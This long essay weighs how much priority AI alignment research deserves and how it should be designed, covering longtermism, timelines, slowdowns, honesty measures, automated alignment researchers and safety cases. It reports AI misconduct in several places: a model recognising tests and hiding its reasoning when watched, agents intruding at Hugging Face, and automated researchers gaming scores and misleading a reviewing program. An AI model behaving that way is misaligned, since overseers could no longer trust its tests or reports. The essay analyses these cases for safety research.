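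Economists can make later benefits count for less by discounting them at a fixed annual rate. Greaves and MacAskill accept that even a modest rate would defeat their argument. At 1 per cent a year with a steady population, an endless future counts for no more than the next 100 years would without discounting. That is ten billion lives, so $100 spent on AI safety saves the equivalent of 0.01 lives, less than half the figure for nets. But at the same rate, a death in 500 years counts for less than a hundredth of a death today, which few people would defend. Masrani argues that we should favour the present because tomorrow may never come. That is a reason to expect fewer future people, which the expected number of lives can already allow for, but not a reason to think that those who do live will matter less.

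A different moral objection is that nobody suffers by never being born. Under Barak's repost of his essay, one reader argued that future people have no moral claims of their own, and that we should protect the future only because people alive today want it to go well. Another asked whether, on this view, a powerful AI could satisfy everyone by lying to them about the future. The first reader admitted that this might follow in theory, but said that people dislike being deceived. Greaves and MacAskill concede that their case for preventing extinction may depend on disputed views about the value of creating people. They think their case for AI safety is more secure, because many people or other conscious beings would exist even under an AI dictatorship, and safety work would improve their lives.

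Barak also refuses to sacrifice living people to "abstract probabilities", and this objection contains two claims. The first is that no calculation about the far future justifies harming anyone now. Greaves and MacAskill largely agree, saying that their argument doesn't justify atrocities and that there is almost always another way to achieve a similar long-term benefit.

The other claim is that people in need today should come before hypothetical ones, and on this the two sides do disagree. A donor who moves $4,000 from bed nets to AI safety can expect one more person to die of malaria. A reader of Barak's essay replied that highway speed limits already trade lives against other goods. That is true, but road deaths are recorded, so the example does not justify giving up a likely rescue for a speculative one. Greaves and MacAskill compare the donor to a Briton deciding whether to fight in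 the Second World War, who might have had a duty to serve even though serving would make only a tiny difference to any particular person. They admit in a footnote that the comparison may fail, because the Briton isn't giving up the chance to save many identified people.

An earlier draft of their paper said that people could often "simply ignore" the effects of their actions over the first 100 or even 1,000 years, except as a tie-breaker. Masrani thought this would excuse neglecting present suffering forever, since there will always be another thousand years to come. The 2021 version more carefully claims that people can find the best options by looking first at far-future effects.

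In *Strong Longtermism, Irrefutability, and Moral Progress* (2020), Chugg thinks most critics are too easy on longtermism when they call it a fine ideal that nobody can put into practice. He argues that concentrating on the long term destroys the means of making progress, including moral progress. Cotton-Barratt agreed that work on futures we can barely imagine may achieve nothing, because nobody finds out whether it is helping, but he would still do some of it, guided by what people learn from nearer problems. Barak demands measurable goals for a similar reason.

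Barak does not extend these objections to dangers in the next few decades. He thinks society prepares too little even for risks that experts have predicted, and that most people would want to act if they heard a convincing case that humanity might soon be destroyed. He says it doesn't matter for that decision whether extinction is twice as bad as the death of half the world's population or "a zillion times worse".

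## How much priority alignment research deserves

Boaz Barak can reject longtermism and still want action on near-term dangers because he separates longtermism from two beliefs that often accompany it: that an existential catastrophe could well happen within decades, and that AI is the most likely cause. In his essay he argues only against longtermism, although he might dispute particular estimates behind the other two beliefs. Barak now works on OpenAI's alignment team.

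Rough arithmetic shows how much of the case for alignment research survives without longtermism, short timelines or fast takeoff.

### Counting only people now alive

Even without longtermism, a 1 per cent risk of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, but the value of research depends on how much of that risk it removes. Greaves and MacAskill guessed that $1 billion of careful spending would remove at least 1 per cent of the risk from AI. If the risk is 1 per cent and their guess is right, the money saves 800,000 expected lives at $1,250 each, whereas malaria nets save a life for about $4,000. The table gives the cost of each expected life saved under other guesses, counting nobody who isn't already born:

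| Risk that AI kills everyone | $1 billion removes 0.01% of the risk | Removes 0.1% | Removes 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $1.25 million | $125,000 | $12,500 |
| 1% | $125,000 | $12,500 | $1,250 |
| 10% | $12,500 | $1,250 | $125 |

On Greaves and MacAskill's cautious assumptions of a 0.1 per cent risk and a 1 per cent reduction in that risk, AI safety saves a life for $12,500, three times the cost of saving one with bed nets. A donor who drops longtermism therefore needs a higher estimate of the risk, or more confidence that the research will reduce it, to conclude that AI safety saves lives more cheaply than nets. The comparison also slightly favours AI safety, because malaria kills mostly small children, who lose more years of life than the average person would in a catastrophe, and because most people now alive would already be dead if the catastrophe came in 90 years.

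Few charities save lives as cheaply as nets do, and governments will pay far more per life. American agencies typically value preventing one death at more than $10 million. If the United States counted only its own 340 million people, put the risk at 1 per cent and expected $1 billion to remove a thousandth of that risk, the spending would save 3,400 lives in expectation, at about $290,000 each. The philosophers Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley have similarly argued that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes.

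Nate Soares of MIRI, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, says experts disagree over whether AI has a 2 to 20 per cent chance of destroying civilisation or a chance above 90 per cent. Someone may choose the higher figure because they think researchers can't solve the problem in time, and would then rather spend money on stopping development than on research. Soares would deal with the worst dangers "by just not going there".

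There is little direct evidence of how much research lowers the risk. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, warned in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024) that research on AI risks could easily take decades to mature. Some of the field's main tools have also become less reliable. In *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra detected about half the time that researchers were testing it, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. These results make research look more necessary but also harder. However, Chan and colleagues cite AI systems that, working on their own, found better solutions to a safety research problem than human experts had. If that becomes common, the same money will buy more research.

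Dropping longtermism also changes which disasters matter most. For a longtermist, extinction is far worse than a pandemic that kills 99 per cent of people, because the survivors could rebuild. If only people now alive count, the two are almost equally bad. A disaster that would kill 100 million people then deserves more attention than extinction if it is 100 times as likely. Work to prevent the misuse of AI for weapons would probably gain funding, and work on controlling much more powerful future systems might lose some.

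Nonzero's *The Case for Shorttermism* (2022) argues that people's concern for themselves and their families should be enough to make them prevent catastrophes. Its example is nuclear war. The head of the Nuclear Threat Initiative put the chance of a catastrophic nuclear event this century at 40 per cent, yet few donors pay for prevention. People who ignore a threat to their own children are unlikely to act for the sake of someone living in 2323, and mentioning that person may make the danger sound remote. The essay concedes that longtermism logically makes the case much stronger. But the nuclear example also gives reason to doubt that the argument from present lives will succeed where longtermism has failed, since people have largely ignored that argument about nuclear weapons.

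### If AGI is probably decades away

Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that AGI arrives in about five years and an 80 per cent chance that it takes about 25. Owen Cotton-Barratt argued in a 2015 paper, *Allocating Risk Mitigation Across Time*, that these odds don't justify devoting most alignment research to the later date. If AGI comes late, many other people will have worked on the problem by then, but if it comes early, only people working now can help.

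One way to put a number on this is to assume that each doubling of the total work done on alignment brings the same benefit. The value of one more researcher is then inversely proportional to the total. If people will have done five times as much work by the late date as by the early one, an extra researcher is five times as effective in the early case. Multiplying effectiveness by probability gives:

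- work aimed at early arrival: 0.2 × 5 = 1.0
- work aimed at late arrival: 0.8 × 1 = 0.8

Early arrival wins even though it is four times less likely. The answer flips if early work is less than four times as effective, or if the chance of early arrival falls below one in six. The advantage needed for early-arrival work to win depends on the probability:

| Chance of early arrival | How many times as effective early-arrival work must be |
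|---|---|
| 5% | 19 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 20% | 4 |
| 33% | 2 |
| 50% | 1 |

If the chance of a software-driven explosion within three years is 10 to 20 per cent, as Erdil estimates, work on the early case needs an advantage of between four and nine times to be the better choice. At Kokotajlo's figure of more than 50 per cent, it needs no advantage. The advantage shrinks as more people take up this work, so the field as a whole should shift towards it only until the two kinds of work are equally valuable.

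The main counter-argument is that work for the long run compounds. Training two researchers this year may add a dozen to the field by 2050, and a good theory developed now is one that later researchers don't have to find themselves. In the example, late-arrival work needs to gain only 25 per cent in value to match early-arrival work, which takes 23 years at 1 per cent growth a year. The case for favouring early arrival is therefore fragile. But the compounding counts only if it wouldn't have happened anyway. Training two researchers now adds little if universities would have trained the same dozen people by 2050.

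Long timelines also don't mean that all the work can wait. If Karnofsky is right that the research could take decades, and some of that time is spent on experiments that must be done in sequence, hiring ten times as many people in 2045 would not make up for a late start.

Much research would be useful whether superintelligence arrives early or late, so the choice is less stark. Mowshowitz thinks a plan is bad if it assumes that superintelligence won't arrive in 2027, or if it assumes that superintelligence will arrive then and has no fallback in case it doesn't.

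### If takeoff is slow

Besides letting researchers learn from weaker systems first, a slow takeoff gives many more people time to join the field, and AI could speed up safety research along with everything else. If the amount of alignment research grew by 40 per cent a year as a result, the first five years of a 15-year takeoff would supply less than 3 per cent of the work done over the whole period. Solving a problem today saves very little time if others could solve it in 2036 in a tenth of the time. If takeoff lasted only three months, researchers would have to do nearly all of their work before it began.

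Chan and colleagues add that society would have more time to respond if AI became superhuman only in narrow fields at first. But they worry that people will lose the expertise to find and fix problems as they take less part in AI research. Later researchers would then have better tools but a poorer understanding of the systems they were checking.

Warnings also help only if someone acts on them. Rodriguez reports that testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway. An AI that recognises tests may behave well in them and badly afterwards, so a slow takeoff could happen without the clear warnings that people who predict one expect. Christiano, who predicts a slow takeoff, has still concluded that the danger is close, and according to Mowshowitz he now wants developers to pause until alignment and security are in a much better state.

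### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

Some critics think that arguments about extinction do harm regardless of their merits, because they draw attention away from people AI is already hurting. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies bias in AI, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, made an influential version of this criticism in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). TESCREAL is an acronym for seven ideologies, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres trace these ideologies to twentieth-century eugenics, and argue that they inspire both the race to build AGI and much of the talk about making it safe. In their view, the race produces systems that harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while its leaders use the language of safety to avoid accountability.

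Even if Gebru and Torres are right about the origins of the idea that AI is dangerous, the idea might still be true. Their technical argument overlaps with the worries of alignment researchers. They say engineers can test a system built for a defined task, but can't properly test one that is supposed to do everything. They conclude that developers should build systems for defined tasks instead of AGI, which would remove much of the need for alignment research.

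Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim about attention in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), which reports three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or stressed its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them much more than catastrophe did.

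These experiments count against the idea that worrying more about one problem leaves less room to worry about another. But they measure how the public reacts to a few headlines, and critics are mostly concerned about people who allocate limited space, time or money. A newspaper has one front page, a legislature has limited days for hearings, and a foundation that gives $10 million to alignment research can't also give it to people denied benefits by faulty software. Testing for that kind of distraction would require tracking grants, hearings and news coverage over several years. The experiments also can't show what happens when people hear about extinction repeatedly, or when companies use the subject to argue for rules that suit them.

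Politics in 2026 provides weaker evidence. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun says that many people on the American left long distrusted AI safety advocates because they saw them as part of the same Silicon Valley tribe as the AI companies. She thinks that after the Hugging Face intrusion, public anger about data centres merged with fear of misaligned agents, and both added to demands for regulation. This is one observer's impression of a few weeks, but it suggests that the two kinds of concern can strengthen each other.

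The intrusion also weakened the contrast between present and future harms, because research that keeps agents within their instructions would have protected a real company in July. That research would do very little for someone rejected by a biased hiring program, so it still competes for money with work on harms of that kind.

### Smith's argument that preparation is futile

Noah Smith doubts that alignment research could help even if an intelligence explosion is on its way. He argued in a Noahpinion essay in November 2026 that there is probably little anyone can do about one:

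1. If AI sets off an explosion once it reaches a certain level of ability, developers will reach that level sooner or later.
2. Halving the pace of progress would only move the date from 2028 to 2030, say, or from 2032 to 2037.
3. Only a complete halt would prevent an explosion, and a halt is impossible. Here Smith draws on the novelist Vernor Vinge, who wrote in 1993 that a law against such machines would merely ensure that someone else built them first.
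4. Once an explosion begins, it immediately leaves alignment research behind. A superintelligent AI might then work out how to align AI, but it would decide on its own goals.

Smith treats the delay in the second step as too short to matter. But if alignment research grew by 40 per cent a year, researchers would do over six times as much in the ten years to 2037 as in the five years to 2032. Slower AI progress would also slow the improvement of researchers' tools, so 20 per cent may be a fairer estimate, but even that would give 3.5 times as much. The extra research would matter a great deal if the problem is nearly within reach, and hardly at all if solving it takes a century.

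The fourth step leaves out the fact that people will have trained the AI that begins the explosion. If that system honestly tries to align its successors, alignment research could speed up along with other research. Mowshowitz instead expects automated researchers' work to become more misaligned with each cycle. Suppose an explosion passes through 20 generations of AI, and each has a 5 per cent chance of introducing a serious flaw that nobody corrects. The chance of avoiding any such flaw is 36 per cent. If earlier research had cut the risk per generation to 0.5 per cent, the chance would be 90 per cent. Real failures might not be independent, but the example shows how research done before an explosion could have a large effect during it.

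If Smith is right anyway, his argument changes which research to fund more than how much. Work aimed at an early explosion would have almost no effect, so in the two-case example most of the money should go to preparing for later arrival. Smith allows that, if progress is steady, slowing it down might give alignment research time to catch up. He also thinks that steady progress at today's rate will make AI superhuman in most fields within a fairly small number of years, and may be just as dangerous as an explosion. Anyone who accepts both points has a strong reason to fund alignment research.

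### Buying time by slowing development

Many AI researchers think a few extra years would be worth having. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It warned that AI might soon automate AI research, that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition prevents any company or country from slowing down alone. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,200 people signed it, including Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki. Both companies endorsed it.

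The letter asked the United States government to back international work on the technical tools and rules that a coordinated slowdown would require, but it did not call for a slowdown. People who disagreed about whether or when to use such tools could therefore sign it. By one count that Mowshowitz reproduces, the signatories made up 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's, though senior researchers signed at much higher rates.

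Barak appears in a copy of the list of signatories in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). In 2022 he had written that humanity "can not and will not halt its progress", but someone can believe that and still want the means to slow it. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, commented beside his signature that safety teams already have to sprint every few months to prevent new risks, and will at some point meet problems that take longer to solve. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines, another AI company, warned that many proposals for a slowdown would concentrate control of AI in a few hands, but he signed because he thought a mechanism invented during a crisis would be worse.

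Others want more than tools. The New York State Assembly (2026) published a letter from the lead authors of three state AI safety laws, who asked the companies to agree on a pace among themselves until alignment progress clearly overtakes capabilities progress. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project prefer an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. The Future of Life Institute wants a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 50,000 people had signed that call when the Center for AI Safety's newsletter described it.

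Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, but on 30 November he announced a delay to Anthropic's next model. Anthropic will start the main training at least six weeks late, in January, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety, WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports. Amodei also wants laws that block the training or release of models above certain levels of ability unless safety has improved to match.

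Voluntary delays are hard to sustain. Rodriguez points out that every week a company waits gives its rivals a chance to win its customers, investors and best researchers, so no company wants to slow down first, even if all of them would prefer a slower race. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety rules have allowed it to relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections. Even a binding agreement would need a measure of progress. Lambert argues in *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, although he still prefers pacing to a pause.

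Competition with China is the most common objection to slowing AI by law. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't train on American models' outputs and copy methods that American companies have already shown to work. An American slowdown would therefore slow China too. ChinaTalk expects that limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the American lead but not eliminate it. Making companies wait longer to release finished models would shrink it even less, but AI would keep improving inside the companies, where a takeoff would begin.

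Slowing down could also lead to deaths that advanced AI would have prevented. About 60 million people die each year. If AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean six million more deaths. Counting only people now alive, a year's delay would still save more lives than it lost, in expectation, if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. If AI could prevent half of all deaths, the delay would have to lower the risk by more than 0.375 points. It is easy to believe that a year of extra research would achieve this if one puts the total risk at 10 per cent, but not if one puts it at 0.1 per cent.

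The benefit of slowing down depends on how much alignment research gets done in the extra time. Six weeks adds about 12 per cent to a year's work. A company could get the same amount of extra work by hiring 12 per cent more researchers for the year, except where one experiment has to wait for another. If the field needs decades of work at today's speed, even Smith's two to five years would not be enough without a lot of help from AI. One commentator whom Mowshowitz quotes used to think slowing down was pointless, but changed his mind when he saw how much agents had sped up the best alignment researchers he knew. He now thinks six more months might decide the outcome. Limits on automated AI research would take those agents away from alignment researchers too, unless regulators could tell alignment work apart from work that makes AI more capable, and exempted it.

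## How alignment research should be designed

Alignment researchers can make good use of extra time only if their methods will still work on far more capable systems. Which methods they should trust to do so depends on how AI systems fail. If failures are gradual and survivable, researchers can build, test, release and repair systems, as most engineers do. If nobody can undo the first serious failure, researchers need good reasons to trust a method before they rely on it.

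Suppose that every new safety method has a 30 per cent chance of failing, independently of the others. A team that notices each failure and tries again has a 0.2 per cent chance of failing five times in a row. To be equally safe, a team with one attempt would need a method less than a hundredth as likely to fail.

A slow takeoff allows more attempts at alignment, but these help only if the failures are visible. Even in a fast takeoff, an early and obvious failure might persuade people to halt.

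### Barak's case for measurable progress

Boaz Barak bases his approach on the principle that "we cannot improve what we cannot measure". Nobody can observe a change in "the chance of extinction", so researchers who work on it directly can't tell whether they are helping. They therefore need a measurable proxy that roughly tracks the danger.

Rough proxies have worked in other fields. Theoretical computer scientists judge an algorithm by how its running time grows on the hardest possible inputs. Barak calls this measure imperfect but credits it with a lot of progress, and he thinks artificial benchmarks have done the same for machine learning. To be useful, a proxy only has to encourage new ideas and gradual improvement.

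He also argues that people can deal with long-term dangers only through a series of short-term improvements. Modern humans probably out-competed the Neanderthals through better tools and social organisation, so whatever might have saved the Neanderthals would also have improved their lives at the time. To prevent nuclear war, Barak would reduce arsenals one warhead at a time. The risk of extinction may not fall in proportion to the number of warheads, but governments can count warheads and negotiate over them. He admits that this approach may fail, but thinks no other is realistic.

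One reader objected that people improve marriages and workplaces without measuring them, which shows that Barak's argument requires feedback but not necessarily numbers. An unhappy spouse or employee can complain, whereas an extinction risk may provide no such feedback until it is too late. Barak's standard is also broader than it sounds, because he counts a mathematical question as a verifiable short-term problem. Solving such a problem has some value even if the feared danger never arrives.

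Barak does not think ordinary product development will solve AI safety. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), he wrote that it "will not be solved on its own". In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), he judged that models become better aligned as they become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes.

### Yudkowsky's case about the first critical try

In an essay on MIRI's website, Yudkowsky argues that testing and repair will fail when they matter most:

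1. At some level of ability, a misaligned AI could kill everyone. A failure above that level leaves nobody to learn from it.
2. Researchers therefore have to develop their methods on systems below that level.
3. The methods must keep working on the first system above it, which will have options that no earlier system had.
4. Some problems will not appear below that level. For example, an AI can't seriously weigh up overpowering its developers until it has a real chance of succeeding.
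5. Success on weaker systems is therefore poor evidence about the "first critical try".

One problem he expects is that an AI will behave well in order to deceive its developers. If we know nothing else about the order in which problems appear, he suggests guessing that this one comes near the middle. About half the alignment problems of superintelligence would then first appear after systems had begun to hide their aims. That fraction is only a guess, but tests of behaviour could easily miss any problem that appears after deception begins.

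Yudkowsky also expects that a rapid gain in ability would break several safeguards at once. His precedent is human evolution, in which natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but people invented contraception once they had developed advanced technology. A fast takeoff would make it more likely that safeguards fail together, but the five steps could also apply to an AI that took years to become dangerous.

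He thinks people would solve alignment within a hundred years if they had unlimited retries. He also accepts that researchers can learn from weaker systems, and could deliberately produce some dangerous behaviour early in the laboratory. For that to be enough, they would have to foresee all the deadly problems, reproduce them, and find solutions that still worked on the stronger system.

The third step is the most disputable. Engineers often rely on structures they have never tested under the worst conditions. Nobody can test a dam with the worst flood in a thousand years, so its designers calculate the load from physics they have checked in many smaller cases. Alignment researchers have no comparable theory of how an AI's aims change as it becomes more capable. The lack of one is a strong reason for caution when a mistake could be fatal, but it also means that Yudkowsky can't show that today's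 methods will almost certainly fail on stronger systems.

Supporters of testing and repair can reply that bad aims would probably develop over several generations of models, and that the first deceptive models would be clumsy. For bad aims to go unnoticed until models reached the critical level, each successive model would have to hide them perfectly while still making mistakes at other tasks. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for instance, left plenty of evidence. Yudkowsky's side can answer that a developer might patch every failure it saw without removing the cause, and that nobody could safely find out whether the last patch worked.

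### A measure of honesty

Researchers could test a model's honesty by asking it neutral questions to find out what it believes, then pressuring it to say something else and counting how often it lies. If a model lies in 200 of 1,000 cases and a new training method cuts this to 20, that is real progress on Barak's view, because users hear fewer lies this year and other teams can try their own methods on the same cases. If users report a kind of lie that the test missed, researchers can add it.

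Suppose that a developer tests 100 models, ten of which would deceive people when it mattered, and the test catches nine of the ten. Later the developer tests 100 more capable models. Ten are again deceptive, but most of these recognise the test and behave well in it, so it catches only one. The share of deceptive models among those that pass has risen from 1.1 to 9.1 per cent, even though the fall in failures from nine to one looks like an improvement. This worry is not just theoretical, because GPT-6 Astra can recognise tests.

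Training a model to pass the test can make the problem worse, because training changes the model in whatever way raises its score. Yudkowsky points out that optimising against a detector of bad thoughts produces some better thoughts and some bad thoughts that are harder to detect. Barak's example of nuclear weapons avoids this difficulty because counting warheads doesn't change them.

Researchers can check whether the test still works by training some models to lie and counting how many the test catches. If it caught fewer with each new generation of models, developers would have a warning while their models were still weak enough to control. However, researchers can only try the test on the kinds of lying model they know how to make, and none of those models will have had a real opportunity to take over.

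Honesty is also hard to measure when nobody knows the right answer. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) discusses training an AI to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will learn to design better ones. This training can only be as good as those tests. If people can't judge whether a new test measures honesty, they can't tell whether the AI has learned to design better tests.

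A rough measure can be good enough to choose between training methods but not good enough to justify an irreversible decision. Barak's examples support using an honesty score to find improvements, but they don't show that a high score makes it safe to release a system that nobody could later switch off. Yudkowsky's argument gives good reasons to doubt that it does.

### What each approach has to assume

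| Approach | What has to be true | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments on current models | Weaker models already show the main ways in which stronger ones fail | Dangerous behaviour that appears only when it could succeed |
| Interpretability, or reading a model's internal workings | Signs of bad aims in today's models mean the same in later ones | Unfamiliar ways of thinking, or training that hides the signs |
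| Theory done in advance | Theorists can describe future systems accurately and finish in time | Systems that don't fit the theory |
| Automated alignment research | People can tell good AI-produced research from bad | Convincing mistakes that reviewers miss |
| Resilience, or limiting harm in society | Harm comes slowly enough, or in small enough pieces, for people to contain it | One failure that overwhelms every defence |

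Interpretability might expose a model that behaves well only when people are watching. Yudkowsky objects that researchers have little idea what goes on inside large models, and that if they discovered a murderous plan in a moderately capable one, they wouldn't know how to build a stronger model without such a plan. The discovery could still save lives if it persuaded developers to stop. His warning about detectors also suggests that developers should use interpretability to inspect finished models, rather than train models to produce good readings.

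An essay on Anthropic's alignment blog proposes combining interpretability with attempts to provoke bad behaviour and monitoring soon after release. It compares these safeguards to the bumpers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. They are meant to give developers many largely independent ways to notice that a model is misaligned, so that they can correct it. The first attempt at aligning a model can therefore fail, but the strategy only works if at least one safeguard catches the problem in time.

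Theoretical research has a discouraging record, though it seems the natural choice for anyone who expects only one attempt at alignment. Yudkowsky says that MIRI tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that would let people shut it down but wouldn't try to get itself shut down. He also thinks that another billion dollars for the field as it stands would produce mostly noise. His argument therefore gives more reason to delay dangerous systems than to expect more theorists to make them safe soon.

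Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience because a model often lacks information about how people will use its output. A request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether a marketer or a fraudster will send it. An email filter with access to the sender and the links is better placed to stop the fraud. Such defences also work against models whose developers took no precautions, but they are much less useful if a single system could defeat them all at once.

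Luuk, who doubts that intelligence alone could produce a fast takeoff, would also focus on restricting what AI systems can do and which secrets they can read, rather than on how intelligent they are. In his simulations, a more intelligent agent is better at choosing which ideas to test, but each test takes just as long. In a digital setting, the superintelligent agent finished 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one. Requiring slow authorisation for some steps cut that advantage to 2.8 times.

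This result depends on the agent waiting for permission, which the agents in the Hugging Face intrusion did not do. Luuk accepts that such limits are weakest where everything happens on computers. He therefore recommends systems that "put physics in the loop", so that software alone can't complete a dangerous action.

### Automated researchers on ten known failures

Alignment researchers have more ideas than they have time to test. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe a safety problem on which AI agents have already outperformed human researchers: how to train a strong model with supervision only from a weaker one. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tried a similar approach on ten problems in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), power seeking,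 and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards).

For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods and shared their results. Each method had about 30 minutes on one chip to train a small model, and the agents could not simply teach it to copy a stronger one. A separate program then calculated how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect score each method had closed:

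share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

If a score rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the method has closed 75 per cent of the gap. Each problem had three to five tests, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each test. With three tests, that is the cube root of the three shares multiplied together. A method that closed 80 per cent of the gap on two tests and nothing on the third would get zero, so agents could not succeed by neglecting a test. The program also rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

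On all ten problems, the best method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further study still worked on models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large. They also reduced bad behaviour in almost every comparison using Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke it. However, in two comparisons on sycophancy, the full team of agents closed only 23 and 29 per cent of the gap.

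Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the problems, allowing up to eight hours for each idea. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the people closed 20 per cent. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' score is also the best of about 150 attempts, so it is inflated by luck. Still, an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while each person received $150 an hour.

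A smaller experiment came closer to the situation that matters for takeoff, in which a weaker AI has to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 created training examples for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 per cent on an alignment test using Petri. The released version, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent.

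### Why the results may not carry over

The models in the main experiment had only about two to seven billion parameters, so even versions several times as large were far from the frontier. Chen and colleagues also chose problems that researchers already knew how to test. Agents can't improve a score for a failure that nobody has discovered, or one too rare to show up in testing. The experiment didn't check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

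Slow experiments could also become a problem. The agents could try hundreds of ideas because each required about half an hour of training. If a failure appears only after an AI has worked for days, each attempted fix will take much longer to evaluate. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment would then improve more slowly than capability, which is easier to measure.

The agents sometimes cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of their 1,601 attempts, and in most of these the agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance. In eight, the agent tried to mislead the program that reviewed its proposals. Chen and colleagues did not report any method from the cheating attempts as a success. But the count includes only the cheating that the monitor detected, and a system determined to avoid detection would be harder to catch.

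Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that automated research could mislead people even if no AI was trying to. Much alignment research depends on judgements that people often get wrong, such as what an experiment on one model shows about its successor. If developers train an AI to produce research that people approve of, its remaining mistakes will tend to be those that people don't notice. Copies of the same AI may also make the same mistakes.

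They are particularly concerned about how researchers combine evidence. Suppose that ten studies look for scheming, meaning the pursuit of a hidden aim, and each has a 50 per cent chance of missing it. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about 0.1 per cent. But if all ten rely on one assumption that has a 5 per cent chance of being false, and they all fail when it is, that chance rises to about 5 per cent. Adding more studies that rely on the same assumption would hardly reduce it.

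In most sciences, later experiments would eventually expose such an error, but in alignment that experiment might be the release of a dangerous system. Bowkis and colleagues do not measure whether AI makes worse mistakes than human researchers, who face the same difficulties. Their argument is compatible with Chen and colleagues' results, because the agents in that study succeeded on problems with clear scores, but it is a reason not to assume that the same agents could judge whether a much stronger model is safe.

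Automation therefore increases the need for good measures. Hundreds of agents trying to raise an outdated honesty score would find its weaknesses much faster than a few people. Someone who expects a fast takeoff may still think automation is worth the risk, because human researchers alone could not keep up. In a slower takeoff, people would have more time to check the agents' work before relying on it.

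### Safety cases before training continues

A safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It sets out the evidence and the assumptions that connect the evidence to the conclusion, so that others can challenge them. Developers could prepare one before releasing a model or before continuing a large training run.

In September 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed that governments consider setting requirements for further development as well as release. Developers might have to show that they had adequate safety measures, such as reliable monitoring of automated research. Governments could also limit how much a model's capabilities may increase in a given period. Independent evaluators might examine a system before its developer used it internally, or work inside the company as inspectors do at nuclear power stations. A safety case would be a natural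 way for a developer to show that it met such requirements.

A safety case written at release would come too late to prevent harm from internal use, as the Hugging Face intrusion showed. But one written before training can't include tests of the model, so it has to rest on predictions based on earlier models.

One solution is to divide training into stages. Before each stage, the developer would predict how the model will behave, including how often it will recognise that it is being tested. Training would continue only if the results matched the predictions closely enough. An unexpected result would be a reason to stop even if the model had done nothing harmful, because it would show that the developer's understanding was wrong.

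These stages fit Barak's demand for short-term progress that people can verify. They would not satisfy Yudkowsky, since one stage might still take the model past the point where a failure is survivable. But the developer would have to state why it expected its methods to work beyond that point. If nobody could give a good reason, the evaluators would need the authority to refuse permission.

A safety case can also be persuasive but wrong. Bowkis and colleagues suggest mapping which pieces of evidence depend on the same assumptions, as some engineers do for other dangerous systems. They also propose that AI condense a large body of research into a few informative studies that people can check carefully. Chan and colleagues warn that badly written rules could let a government slow down every company except one it favoured.

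### Work worth doing on every view

Better ways to check alignment tests would help both sides. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team use AI to hide mistakes in a collection of research papers and another use AI to find them. Researchers could also give non-experts problems that normally only experts can judge, and measure whether AI assistance leads them to the right answer. For Barak, this work would improve the proxies, while for Yudkowsky it could show that people had been trusting the wrong ones.

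Predicting the next model's failures would address their main disagreement more directly. Chen and colleagues propose training a forecasting system on earlier generations of AI, using only what researchers knew before each new model appeared. A long record of accurate forecasts would be some evidence that lessons carry over to stronger systems, while repeated wrong forecasts would support Yudkowsky. Neither result could show what will happen at the first capability level where failure is fatal, but developers would have a better basis for deciding whether to approach it.

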